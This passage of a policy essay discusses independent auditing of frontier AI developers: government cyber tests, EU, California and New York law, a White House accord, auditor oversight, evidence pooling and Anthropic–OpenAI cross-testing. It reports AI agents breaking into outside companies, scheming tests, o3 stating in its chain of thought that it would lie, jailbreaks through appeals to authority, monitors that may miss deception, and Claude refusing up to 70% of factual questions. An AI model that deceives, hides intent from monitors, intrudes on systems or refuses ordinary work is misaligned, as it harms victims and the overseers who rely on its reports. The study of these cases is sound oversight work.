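The institute concluded that the result supports the "Critical" rating for both models, but its test had limits. Nobody was defending the network, whereas a real company might notice an intruder and shut it out. A setup error also gave the models more initial access than the institute had intended. In the 2025 version of OpenAI's framework, one way to reach a "Critical" rating was the ability to break into *many* hardened real-world systems unaided. Success on one simulated network is strong but not conclusive evidence of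 that ability.

Developers can gain from calling their own products dangerous, so those claims need checking too. Transformer quotes Sam Altman suggesting, in remarks about Anthropic's Mythos, that "fear-based marketing" helps a company justify keeping control of AI. A government test on a network the developer did not build makes it much less likely that a rating is only marketing.

The institute ran the models with their safeguards off, so its result leaves open how hard it would be to get past them.

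### Who decides whether to release a model

The institute has also tested safeguards, and its work on the earlier GPT-5.5 led to the sharpest criticism of voluntary testing. Its experts took six hours to find a universal jailbreak, which worked against OpenAI's cyber protections in general. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem and that its own outside testers had confirmed this. Transformer reports that the institute could not properly test the final version and that OpenAI released it anyway. The fix may have worked, but the public had to rely on OpenAI's account.

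Shakeel Hashim argues in the Transformer article that no developer should make such a decision alone. He is right that testing achieves little if the company can ignore the result. But a much weaker power than a veto would have helped in this case. If the law had required OpenAI to wait until the institute retested the final safeguards, the company would have lost a few days, and everyone else would have learned whether the fix worked.

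The order against Fable 5 showed the danger of letting a government block releases. Anthropic had to suspend access on evidence that it said it had received only verbally. The power to block releases therefore needs written reasons, a deadline for the government's decision, and an appeal to someone with clearance to read the secret evidence. Without these safeguards, companies would have to trust the government without being able to check its claims, as the public now does with the companies.

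A power over release would also not cover models that a developer uses only internally. *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, by the campaign group secureainow, makes this objection to nearly all the AI bills that were before Congress in May. The group wants Congress to require regular assessments of whole companies, including their internal models. A company could quietly withdraw from METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, but not from an assessment that the law requires.

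### What the law requires in December 2026

The European Union has the strongest powers over frontier models. Its AI Act has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce them through its AI Office. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10^25 calculations. The Commission's powers over these models increase in steps:

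1. Under Article 91 it can demand documents and information.
2. If these are not enough to judge whether the developer complies, or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself under Article 92. It can appoint independent experts, and can demand access through an API or "further appropriate technical means", including source code.
3. Under Article 93 it can require the developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
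4. Under Article 101 it can fine a developer that breaks the rules or refuses access up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

An evaluator working under contract has no equivalent of the second power. The Act does not explicitly mention model internals, so a developer might dispute whether "technical means" includes reading activations. The duties also apply mainly once a developer puts a model on the EU market, so the Act is less useful for examining a model that only the developer's staff use.

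Developers can show that they comply with the Act by signing the Commission's Code of Practice. Unlike the Act itself, the Code requires them to have qualified independent evaluators test each systemic-risk model. Signatories can skip the test if the model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already been through the process, or if they searched early and found nobody suitable. The Code's example of such a search is a public call open for 20 working days. Because there are so few qualified evaluators, the second exception could excuse a developer quite often, so the regulator should check whether the developer offered terms that a serious evaluator could accept.

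California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies on disclosure. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 calculations and places more duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. When they release a model, they must publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments and the extent to which outsiders took part in them. Unlike most rules, SB 53 also covers developers' internal use of their models. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from that use.

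SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those made reasonably and in good faith. California's attorney general can sue over violations, while an evaluator who discovers that a company's public account differs from its private one can at most publish the difference, if the contract allows.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. As amended, it closely follows California's law, but it gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, while California usually gives them 15 days. It also creates an office for frontier AI inside the state's financial regulator.

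| Measure | Who discloses | What, and to whom | How fast | Independent audit required? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developers of models with systemic risk | Documents on request, and serious incidents, to the AI Office | Incidents "without undue delay" | No |
| EU Code of Practice | Developers that sign it | A safety framework, model reports and incident reports, to the AI Office | Model report by release. First incident report in 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | No, but outsiders must test the model, with two exceptions |
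| California SB 53 | Frontier developers, with fuller duties for large ones | Framework and model reports to the public. Incidents and internal-use summaries to the Office of Emergency Services | Model report by release. Incidents in 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | No |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Large frontier developers | Framework to the public, incidents to the new state office | Incidents in 72 hours | No |
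| US executive order of June 2026 | Developers that volunteer | Access to the model, to federal agencies | Up to 30 days before release to other partners | No |
| White House accord | The six companies that signed | Auditors' reports, to a committee of the company's own board | Auditor hired by 31 December 2026 | Yes, but only as a voluntary pledge |

None of these laws requires independent audits of companies. A bill proposed in Illinois would require audits to verify that companies follow their own safety policies. AVERI has endorsed the bill.

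California's SB 53 allows fines of at most $1 million per violation. A developer with annual revenue of $20 billion takes in that much in about 26 minutes, while its maximum EU fine would be $600 million. The California fine alone would not change many decisions, but missing a deadline there could still harm the company if it damaged its reputation or helped someone suing it.

Deadlines for reporting incidents also have a gap. California's 15 days start when the developer discovers the incident, and a developer that isn't looking for incidents may not discover them. *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework* (Freedman and Hadfield, 2026) points out that Anthropic's models had broken into three outside companies months before Anthropic noticed. Anthropic discovered the break-ins when it reviewed its records after OpenAI's announcement. An auditor with a right to search the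 same records might have found them sooner, so developers need a duty to monitor as well as a duty to report.

How a law defines an incident matters as much as its deadline for reporting one. Most of the incidents that California's law counts as critical involve death, injury or a catastrophe. The law also counts a model deceiving its developer to escape control, but only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. OpenAI could argue that the attack on Hugging Face, which injured nobody, did not qualify. The EU Code is clearer because it sets a five-day deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches.

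No federal AI statute penalizes developers for failing to report incidents. Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that the administration's new AI task force told developers in October to report them and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". That month, Senators Maria Cantwell and Mike Rounds urged the administration to make safety standards and independent testing mandatory, according to Johnson (2026) in *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security*. Duball writes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump opposes new AI legislation and Congress is at an impasse.

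Courts can compel disclosure without any new AI law. Duball describes a class action that sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, partly under California's existing law against computer intrusion. If the case goes ahead, the plaintiffs could demand records that METR's investigators never saw, though the copyright case over ChatGPT's logs suggests that this could take years.

### The White House accord

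On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers. Each company should have controls that monitor its models, an internal team that checks the controls, an outside auditor or evaluator who assesses whether they work, and an independent board committee that receives the reports and makes sure the problems get fixed.

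The design is sensible and covers controls during training as well as after release. But the accord creates no legal duty. Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves.

It originally had no dates either. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists those the companies agreed to in early December. By 31 December each company should form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 it should have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a board committee meeting. There is no deadline for the auditors to finish.

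Companies will hire auditors a month before they have to settle the standards that their controls must meet, and they will write those standards themselves. An auditor could therefore truthfully report that a company meets its own standard, even if that standard is very low. Auditors should insist on the right to criticise the standard as well as check compliance with it.

The accord also fails to define who may act as an auditor, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) gives the example of a developer that hires as its auditor the firm that helped design its controls. Desai's company sells such assessments and would benefit from stricter rules on qualifications, but the accord does leave these points undefined.

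Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, called the accord "a start", and its text acknowledges that turning the measures into law may eventually make sense. A legislator could do much of this by defining independence, setting a date for the report and making a rule on publication.

### Legal protection for employees and researchers

SB 53's whistleblower protections cover only employees whose work involves assessing or managing the risk of critical incidents. Frontier developers may not punish them for warning the attorney general, a federal authority or a manager about a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law. Large developers must also give them an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. An engineer on another team who notices that a monitor is off would have to rely on California's more general whistleblower law.

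The EU's whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. It protects contractors as well as employees and, in some circumstances, people who go to the press, for instance when the authorities have failed to act on a report. Protecting people who talk to the press matters because journalists sometimes learn things that auditors do not. According to Duball, The New York Times used internal emails in September to report that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about security months before the Hugging Face attack.

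Neither law lists embedded evaluators among the people to whom an employee may safely report, but the directive allows an outside organisation to run a company's internal reporting channel. A developer could perhaps give that role to its evaluator, which would legally protect at least some of the evaluator's conversations with staff. Legislators could achieve the same more simply by adding accredited auditors to the list.

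Outside researchers need a different protection called a safe harbour, which is a promise that nobody will sue or prosecute them for honest testing. Someone who attacks a chatbot's safeguards may break the company's terms of service, and possibly laws against computer intrusion. Since 2022 the US Justice Department has told prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research. That policy does not stop a company from suing researchers or closing their accounts, and it is unclear how far it covers someone who tests whether a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice. The June order tells prosecutors to give priority to cases of AI-assisted hacking and does not mention researchers.

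The EU Code goes further by requiring signatories to give some independent evaluators free access to their most capable models after release. Signatories must not retaliate against these evaluators for testing the models or publishing their findings. The evaluators must respect users' data and follow the company's disclosure policy, which normally can't delay publication by more than 30 working days. These terms are better for evaluators than those in most of the contracts they have negotiated.

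Brundage and colleagues also want safe harbours for auditors, but only for those who follow established good practice, so that people harmed by a careless test can still claim compensation. The UK institute's testing accident in July is a good argument for that condition.

### Who checks the auditors

If private firms audit developers, someone has to make sure that the audits are good. The lightest design is accreditation, in which a professional body checks auditors' competence and independence before they start. Brundage and colleagues propose tiers of certification with endorsements for particular specialties, so that a firm qualified to examine information security would not automatically be qualified to judge biological risks. Accreditation keeps out unqualified auditors, but it can still let through poor audits by qualified firms that want to keep their clients.

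They therefore also propose an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which has overseen the auditors of US listed companies since the Enron scandal. For AI, a nonprofit would write the standards, subject to final approval by the government, and could withdraw a bad auditor's accreditation. Because its staff would not be civil servants, it could probably pay enough to hire people who understand frontier models.

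The accounting board's record shows why audits need to be inspected. In 46% of the audits it reviewed in 2023, it found at least one case in which the auditors had not gathered enough evidence for their opinion. The board deliberately picks many risky audits, so the rate for all audits is probably lower. But accountants have had a century to develop their methods, while auditors of frontier AI have had a few years and nobody yet reviews their working papers.

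The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill in Congress, would license Independent Verification Organizations. These outside bodies would judge whether a developer's safety framework keeps catastrophic risks within acceptable bounds, which is harder than checking whether the developer follows it. Freedman and Hadfield argue that licensing would create a market for this work and draw experts out of the AI companies. Freedman runs Fathom, a group that campaigns for such bodies.

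A market could also reward leniency if developers choose and pay their own verifiers, as happened with credit-rating agencies before 2008. A regulator could prevent much of this by assigning verifiers to companies, or by comparing each verifier's past verdicts with the incidents that followed and withdrawing the licences of those that kept missing problems. The comparison would work for frequent, smaller failures but would come too late for a catastrophe.

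Governments can also create demand for audits without regulating anyone, by refusing to buy models that haven't been audited. Brundage and colleagues recommend especially strict requirements for health and defence. This approach depends on agencies being willing to go without a model they want. The NSA reportedly used Anthropic's Mythos during the Pentagon's dispute with the company, which suggests that agencies may find this difficult.

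Insurers could also demand audits, but Freedman and Hadfield note that they struggle to price the risk without independent evidence. Some insurers have asked regulators for permission to exclude AI from their policies. Brundage and colleagues want governments to settle those requests quickly and to require developers that sell to the state to have insurance that explicitly covers AI risks.

### Objections to compulsory audits

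Auditors and regulators may grow too close to the companies they examine. This has happened even in accounting. In 2019 KPMG paid a $50 million penalty after its staff had obtained secret lists of the audits that the oversight board planned to inspect, and then improved the paperwork for those audits. A former board employee had brought some of the information to KPMG, and a current employee who hoped to work there leaked more. A cooling-off period before board staff could join KPMG would have made both leaks less likely. The case also suggests that inspectors should choose their targets late and tell few people. It is a weaker argument against supervision itself, because without the board there would have been no inspections.

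Compulsory audits may also become box-ticking exercises. If the law lists the tests, developers will train their models to pass them, and the list will be out of date within months. Brundage and colleagues share this worry, so they would let auditors define their own measures. A law can require auditors to answer certain questions, such as whether the developer would notice a rogue agent, and leave the methods to the auditors and the supervising body. Frequent retesting also helps. Desai cites a new service that combines a conventional security audit with technical tests repeated every quarter, offered by the US accountants' association and AIUC, a company that certifies AI agents.

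Cost is a serious objection to requiring full audits of small companies. METR estimates that a full incident investigation would cost $10 million, which is 0.05% of annual revenue for a developer earning $20 billion but 20% for one earning $50 million. Desai warns that an expensive process would shut smaller firms out. Legislators can avoid most of this harm by exempting companies below a revenue threshold, such as the $500 million in California's law. That would also exempt a small company that trained a frontier model, so the exemption should probably not cover any model that reaches a dangerous level of capability in government tests.

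Competition law is a less obvious obstacle. The accord's signatories have agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards, and after signing it, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that developers were "moving together as one". Competition authorities are wary of such statements about rivals. Competitors are usually allowed to agree on a technical safety standard, especially if others can take part and use it. An agreement to delay their products or boycott a strict auditor would be much riskier. A public supervisor would reduce the problem because it could set the standard, assign the auditors and compare the companies' results itself, so the companies would need to agree on little among themselves.

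## Combining findings from parties that each see a part

A regulator, a company's board or a large customer may end up with several reports on the same developer, each based on a different part of the evidence. Counting the favourable ones is a poor way to combine them, because two reports support a claim much better than one if they are based on different evidence, but may be worth little more than one if both are based on the same file from the developer.

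### How much a second audit adds

In this constructed example, a regulator thinks a developer's safety claim is 80% likely to be true, so the odds in its favour are 4 to 1. An audit is four times as likely to pass if the claim is true as if it is false. A pass therefore multiplies the odds by four, to 16 to 1, and the chance that the claim is false falls from 20% to

1 ÷ (16 + 1) ≈ 0.059, or 5.9%.

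If a second team gathers its own evidence and the claim passes again, the odds that it is true rise to 64 to 1, and the chance that it is false falls to about 1.5%.

Now suppose both teams worked from the same developer-supplied log, and the first team could have gone wrong only because the log was missing something. The second team was then bound to reach the same result, so its pass adds no evidence and the chance stays at 5.9%.

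A second reading of the log helps if the first team may have been careless. Suppose each team passes every true claim and 25% of false ones. For 15% of false claims, no team can detect the problem from the log. For the rest, each team overlooks it about 12% of the time.

| Chance that the claim is false | After one pass | After two | After five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each team gathers its own evidence | 5.9% | 1.5% | 0.02% |
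| Same log, and only the log can mislead | 5.9% | 5.9% | 5.9% |
| Same log, and teams also make mistakes | 5.9% | 3.9% | 3.6% |

In the last case, no number of readings can bring the chance much below 3.6%, because nobody has checked the log itself.

Real reviews often overlap in this way. Bowman and colleagues note that Anthropic published its first sabotage risk report with two reviews, one by its own staff and one by METR. METR could judge the argument without worrying about an employer, but both reviews depended on what Anthropic knew and chose to provide. METR's later tests of Claude Opus 4.6 provided more independent evidence because METR produced the results itself.

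Evaluators can also share a weakness if they use the same methods. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* offers Petri, a free tool that uses AI agents to create test environments for other models. A shared tool makes results easier to compare, but if every evaluator used it with the same settings, they would all miss the same behaviour.

### Asking a third party directly

Financial auditors have long checked how much cash a company has by writing to its bank, so that they don't have to rely on the company's own records. The bank replies to the auditors directly. The company gives the bank permission to answer but should never handle the request or the reply.

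Wirecard, a German payments company, collapsed in June 2020 after €1.9 billion, about a quarter of its balance sheet, turned out to be missing. The Financial Times reported that its auditor, EY, had failed for three years to ask a Singapore bank directly about large sums that Wirecard supposedly kept there. EY had relied instead on documents and screenshots from Wirecard and from a trustee who was said to manage the money. Wirecard later claimed that the cash was at two banks in the Philippines. EY received papers confirming this, but when the banks saw them, both said the papers were false and Wirecard was not a client.

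EY therefore had several documents that agreed with one another, but all of them came through people connected with Wirecard. An auditor has to find the bank's address independently, because a client that can forge a statement can also supply a contact who will confirm it.

AI auditors could use direct confirmation for some of a developer's statements.

| Developer's statement | Who could confirm it | What could go wrong |
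|---|---|---|
| A training run used a certain amount of computing power | The cloud provider | The provider may own part of the developer |
| The company warned affected customers on a certain date | The customers | The developer picks which customers the auditor asks |
| Outside testers found no serious problem | The testers | A contract forbids them to answer |
| The company has reported every break-in by its agents | Victims and the police | Some victims do not know what happened |

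Cloud providers can have a financial stake in the AI developers they supply. Microsoft, which sells computing power to OpenAI, also owns roughly 27% of the company, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (Ehsan, 2026). An auditor should still ask Microsoft, but should compare its answer with the electricity bills.

The method covers much less of an AI company than of an ordinary one. A bank keeps a complete second record of its client's account, whereas each of a developer's customers can confirm only its own dealings, even with signed receipts. For internal deployment, there may be no second record. A bank can also answer with a single figure, but no third party has such a figure for a model's safety.

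### Comparing declarations with measurements

Nuclear inspectors start with the operator's account and then take measurements. Countries that have agreed to full safeguards declare their nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Its inspectors count and weigh items, measure radiation, take samples for laboratory analysis, and use seals and cameras to watch the material between visits. They also check that the totals add up. If a plant starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 120 kg and ships 100 kg, it should have 520 kg left. If the inspectors find 517 kg, they have to decide whether measurement error could explain the missing 3 kg.

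In 1992 North Korea declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium, all in 1990. Plutonium slowly decays into americium, so inspectors could estimate when the plutonium in their samples had been separated. The results suggested that North Korea had separated plutonium on several occasions. It then refused to let inspectors visit two suspected waste sites. The inspectors could discover the discrepancy without a leaked document because the operator could not change how fast plutonium decays.

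An AI auditor could add up computing power in a similar way. A developer with 100,000 AI chips has 72 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If its records of training, research, customer use and idle time total 66 million, the missing 6 million equal about 8,300 chips running all month. The auditor should get the number of chips from the seller, not from the developer's inventory.

Small errors matter in both fields. The IAEA treats 8 kg of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb, so in a plant that handles 8 tonnes a year, a 1% error could conceal enough for ten bombs. In the AI example, a 1% error could conceal 1,000 chips, plenty to run a group of unmonitored agents.

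The comparison with nuclear inspection fails for a model's weights. Taking inventory can reveal that plutonium was stolen, but not that weights were copied, because copying leaves the original intact. Computer logs also don't age in a way that shows when they were made. And nuclear inspectors have treaty rights, though even these had to be expanded after the 1991 Gulf War, when the IAEA learned that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme partly at a site its inspectors regularly visited, because they had been checking only the material Iraq declared.

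### When Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models

Competitors can produce separate evidence too. In the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each ran their internal safety tests on the other's public models, and both published results in August. Both companies relaxed some of their models' safeguards to allow the tests. OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 through the public interface and compared them with four of its own models. Anthropic looked for flattery, whistleblowing, self-preservation and help with misuse, according to Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems*.

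| Test | Who ran it | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Obeying the operator's instructions when a user objects | OpenAI | The Claude models did slightly better than OpenAI's best |
| Resisting jailbreaks | OpenAI | The Claude models generally did worse than o3 and o4-mini |
| Answering factual questions without looking them up | OpenAI | The Claude models refused up to 70% of questions, while o3 and o4-mini answered more and made more errors |
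| Scheming in 13 invented situations, with 100 runs of each | OpenAI | o3 and Sonnet 4 schemed least, and the two companies' models differed little overall |
| Cooperating with misuse | Anthropic | o3 was the most robust, while GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini cooperated more often |

Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) reports that none of the models seemed seriously misaligned, although some gave detailed instructions for making drugs. For o3, the exercise resembled the second audit in the example, because OpenAI had already found that its reasoning models did well and Anthropic reached a similar result using its own scenarios. The two sets of tests were not fully independent, because models may recognise both as artificial.

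OpenAI warned against direct comparisons between the companies. It had developed many of its attacks against its own models and then reused the same prompts on Claude. This probably made Claude look better, since an attack tuned to one model often fails on another. In one jailbreak test, the Claude models' scores rose to match o3's once OpenAI accounted for mistakes by its automatic grader. The exercise covered only public models, and OpenAI had released GPT-5 by the time the results came out. Neither company examined the other's training or internal deployment.

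Some details were more useful than the scores. In one test, a user tried to persuade a model acting as a maths tutor to break its rule against giving full solutions. o3 was more likely to give in to an appeal to authority, such as a message from a "program director", and Sonnet 4 to a claim that the rules had changed during the conversation. A company that tests only with the tricks its own models fall for could miss the other weakness. OpenAI also found that when the models deceived, o3 usually wrote in its chain of thought that it was going to lie, whereas Opus 4 often avoided such language. A monitor that works on one company's models may therefore fail on another's.

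The companies nearly repeated the exercise in 2026. They discussed a binding agreement to test each other's released models through an API without keeping each other's data, according to *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*, in which the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻 summarises reporting by The Information. Ehsan writes that the talks reached the contract stage before they were abandoned for unknown reasons. By early December neither company had announced another round.

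### What rivals can contribute, and why they hesitate

A rival AI company has staff who train similar models, internal tests that no outsider has seen, and enough computing power to run them many times. It also gains from finding faults, while an evaluator that hopes for another contract may lose by finding them. A rival's favourable report is therefore unusually convincing, but an unfavourable one needs transcripts that somebody else can reproduce. Two companies that test each other every year may still go easy on each other to avoid a harsh report in return.

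Ehsan, writing for investors, describes the commercial obstacles. A rival with access to a model learns where it fails and can train a cheaper imitation on its answers (distillation). The deal under discussion in 2026 offered little that a paying customer could not get, but developers restrict how rivals use their models. Anthropic had barred OpenAI from its tools over a terms-of-use dispute in the same month that the two companies published their joint results.

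Liability may be the harder problem. If a rival warns a company in writing and the company releases the model anyway, anyone the model harms can use the warning in court. Elon Musk said that the liability "would be enormous". The same liability that makes such warnings useful to the public gives a company's lawyers a reason not to ask for them. Ehsan argues that requiring every developer to take part would solve this, since no company could then avoid a written record of warnings by opting out.

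Competition law adds another risk. On 18 September 2026, four subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, alleging that the companies illegally agreed to slow AI development. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports that the plaintiffs do not object to companies slowing down individually. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, notes that the complaint relies on the companies' public statements.

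The companies had already disagreed about the antitrust risk. According to Digi.no's *OpenAI samarbeider med Anthropic og Google om KI-sikkerhet*, OpenAI's Chris Lehane said that the companies needed no antitrust exemption to coordinate on safety, while Anthropic's Dario Amodei wanted the government at least to enable talks about it. Lehane's position seems more defensible for testing than for the pace of development, because companies that exchange test results can still each decide alone whether to delay a model.

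An outside evaluator could remove several of these obstacles by collecting the companies' tests and running all of them on all the models. Companies would not learn which questions the others use, and keeping each model's raw answers from rivals would prevent distillation.

### Pooling evidence

When several evaluators examine different parts of a claim, their reports do not reinforce one another in the way that two audits of the same part do. Suppose that a claim depends on four conditions, which are unrelated to one another. Three evaluators have each made one condition 95% likely, and nobody has checked the fourth, which the regulator considers 80% likely. The chance that the whole claim is true is

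0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.80 ≈ 0.69, or 69%.

Raising the probability of the unchecked condition to 95% would bring the combined probability to 81%, while making one of the other three conditions certain would bring it only to 72%. The next evaluator should therefore examine the unchecked condition, even if a company would prefer another report on its strongest point.

Shared incident databases combine cases from parties that have each seen only some of them. A good model is the system NASA has run for the US aviation regulator since 1976, which collects confidential safety reports from pilots and others. NASA removes their names and cannot punish them, and people who promptly report an unintentional mistake can usually avoid a penalty. An AI version would need to record where the evidence for each case came from. Otherwise, a single break-in described in a company's statement, three newspapers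 and a lawsuit could be mistaken for five incidents, or for one incident confirmed by five independent sources.

Two separate lists can also help investigators estimate how many incidents nobody has reported. Suppose developers list 60 incidents, victims list 40, and 12 appear on both. The developers knew of 12 of the victims' 40 cases, or 30%. If they know of 30% of all incidents, the total is about

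60 ÷ 0.30 = 200.

The two lists together contain 88 incidents, so about 112 are on neither. This estimate is reliable only if the lists are independent. If victims often learn of an incident from the developer, the lists will overlap more and the estimate will be too low. Serious incidents are also more likely to reach both lists, which lowers the estimate too.

Some evidence is too sensitive for a shared database, so a trusted body could receive it in confidence from developers, customers, evaluators and intelligence services. The body could, for example, detect an attacker who asks Claude for one part of a malicious program, ChatGPT for another and Gemini for a third, even though each developer sees only a harmless request. It could also match a victim's traces to a developer's records, as OpenAI and Hugging Face eventually did themselves. But it would attract thieves, so it should leave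 most records with their owners and request them only when it has something to compare.

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a body that could do some of this, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which they hope to launch by early 2027 (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*). It would set standards for testing models, reporting incidents and certifying auditors. Nobody has said what enforcement powers it would have.

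李 reports in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* that the founders of a planned AI safety organisation have not decided whether it will test models itself, and do not expect to include Meta or many developers of open models at first. The possible scientific advisers include METR's founder, Beth Barnes, though the organisers had not approached everyone on their list. Her expertise would be valuable, but if METR helped to write the standards, its audits would be a less independent check on whether those standards were good.

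A body that three developers run can reasonably exchange technical warnings, but it is poorly placed to judge those developers. Customers and victims would have little reason to trust it with evidence against its founders. A public regulator would be better placed to combine evidence from all sides, particularly if it could require companies to hand over evidence they would rather not share. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that three bills in Congress would each create a new regulator for advanced AI in the Commerce Department.

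### When evaluators disagree

Evaluators who seem to disagree may have tested different things. Before anyone decides who is right, the evaluators should compare the model version, the dates, the safeguards and the exact claim in each evaluation. They should then compare the records they saw, since one team may have had a file that the other lacked.

Suppose one evaluator reports that a company's monitor caught 40 of 50 planted harmful actions, and another reports 25 of 50. If the two sets of actions were equally hard to catch, a gap this large would arise by chance about 0.2% of the time. The evaluators can swap their planted actions and repeat the test. If each gets roughly the other's earlier result, one set was harder to catch and both figures were right. Their combined report should give both figures, because the 65% average doesn't describe the monitor's performance on either set.

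If the parties still disagree, they can design a further test together and write down beforehand which results would change each side's mind. If no such test is possible, they should publish both opinions with the reasons for each.

How much a failed audit counts depends on what the auditors found. If audits pass 80% of true claims and 20% of false ones, one pass and one failure based on separate evidence cancel out, so the claim in the first example is 80% likely again. But if the failed audit found a customer whose safeguards were off without approval, the claim that no such customer exists is false, however many other audits it has passed.

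### Finding what nobody checked

Gaps are easy to miss because each report covers only its own subject. A reader can find them by listing every condition a claim depends on, who checked it, and where the material came from. Here is such a list for a hypothetical claim that a developer stops harmful actions by its internal agents.

| Condition | Who checked it | Where the material came from |
|---|---|---|
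| Monitoring covers every agent | Two evaluators | The same list of agents, from the developer |
| The monitor recognises harmful actions | Two evaluators | Actions that each evaluator designed |
| Staff respond in time | One evaluator | The developer's alerts and a victim's logs |
| Nobody can switch off the monitor unnoticed | Nobody | None |

The first condition has had two checks, but both relied on the same list. Only the second has two separate sets of evidence. No one has checked the last, perhaps because each evaluator assumed that another was responsible for it. The person who keeps the list should have no stake in the result and should be able to commission the missing check.

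The real pilots at OpenAI have gaps of this kind. They cover alignment, training, monitoring and model internals, so even four excellent reports would not establish whether a thief could copy the weights or how ChatGPT affects vulnerable users. Other testers may cover some of the missing subjects, but readers can only find out if somebody lists what every tester was asked to examine.

The list should also include refusals. In September 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) relayed reports that the UK AI Security Institute would not get to test new models from either company. It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined. The institute has since published results for two of OpenAI's latest models, but readers could not learn from published results alone which models it had requested and not received. A conditions disclosure covers such refusals.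 Evaluators could also end each report with the most important question that nobody asked them to answer.
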